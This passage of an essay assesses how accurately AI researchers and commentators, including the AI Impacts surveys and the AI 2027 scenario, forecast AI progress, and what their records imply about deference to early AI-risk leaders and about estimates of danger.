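The last forecast in the table comes from the fourth AI Impacts wave, which surveyed more than 1,000 researchers. Although they were the people closest to the technology, their forecast was nearly three decades too late, and the event happened less than two years after they made it. Todd also thought it unlikely, giving it a 7% chance by the end of 2027. But most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on employment or economic growth by now.

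Todd has an interest in the result because he helped found one of the organisations that promoted AI risk. But the comparison prominently includes his own misses, and he made several of the forecasts formally on the panel, where others can check them.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and others published in April 2025, is one of the forecasts that held up best. Todd estimates that actual progress has been 70% to 90% as fast as it described. Clarke's respondents named Kokotajlo among their most frequent sources for timelines, and members who relied on him therefore predicted near-term progress better than those who followed surveys of AI researchers. Members who relied on Cotra's later dates were less prepared for 2026, although those dates have not yet arrived.

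### What a good record shows about early movers

People who took fast AI progress seriously in the 2010s deserve some credit. When Karnofsky gave transformative AI at least a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years, many experts would have considered the idea fanciful, but a decade later his estimate looks reasonable. If followers chose leaders who understood AI better than most people did, at least some of their deference was warranted.

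How much credit the optimists deserve depends on how far the forecasts differed. In 2025 the most optimistic quarter of the panel's experts gave an 81% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, while the least optimistic quarter gave 30%. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one of these problems. The optimists had given this outcome 2.7 times the probability that the least optimistic group had (0.81/0.30), so an observer's trust in the optimists relative to that group should rise by the same factor.

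A long list of correct forecasts can add little evidence. Someone who expected fast progress in general would have beaten the others on mathematics, programming and task length for the same reason. The formula for correlated opinions also applies here, so five forecasts whose errors have a correlation of 0.8 are worth about as much as 1.2 independent ones (5/4.2). When progress is faster than expected, the boldest forecasters look best whether or not they reasoned well. Yudkowsky's early forecasts of nanotechnology and a rapid breakthrough by a small team were also bold, but they did not come true at the time.

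*AI 2027* appeared about a decade after the first leaders moved, when AI risk was already a joint top priority. Its accuracy shows that Kokotajlo understood AI well in 2025, but it is weak evidence about how well anyone judged the arguments in 2014.

### Why good forecasts don't settle the danger

Correctly forecasting AI's capabilities doesn't settle how AI will affect people. Suppose a sceptic once gave advanced AI a 10% chance of arriving by some date and a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe if it arrived, for a total risk of 0.2%. An enthusiast gave 50% and 20%, for a total of 10%. If the AI then arrives, the sceptic's estimate rises to 2% and the enthusiast's to 20%.

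The enthusiast was clearly better at predicting AI, and the gap between the enthusiast's and the sceptic's estimates has shrunk from a factor of 50 to a factor of ten. The remaining disagreement is entirely about danger, which the AI's arrival has not tested. A good record on capabilities can't replace the enthusiast's reasons for expecting danger, but it should make the sceptic listen to them more carefully, especially if the same understanding of AI produced both forecasts. Company leaders also forecast capabilities better than most, and many of them expect AI to turn out well.

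Accuracy is also a poor guide to who thought independently. If Maya copied Kokotajlo's timeline in 2022 without reading his reasons, her forecast has done as well as his. Similarly, a teacher who suspects two students of copying learns little from the answers they both got right, because both may have known the material. Shared mistakes are better evidence of copying. If the students both missed five questions, each with three wrong options, and chose the same wrong option every time, the probability of that happening by chance is 1 in 243, assuming that no wrong option is especially tempting.

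Forecasters who work independently should likewise make different mistakes, while those who follow a leader should repeat that leader's unusual ones. A test of this would have to allow for mistakes that nearly everyone made, such as expecting slow progress in mathematics. The expert panel already has dated forecasts on hundreds of named questions. Its organisers could ask panellists whose views they rely on, then check whether those who name the same source also make the same unusual mistakes.
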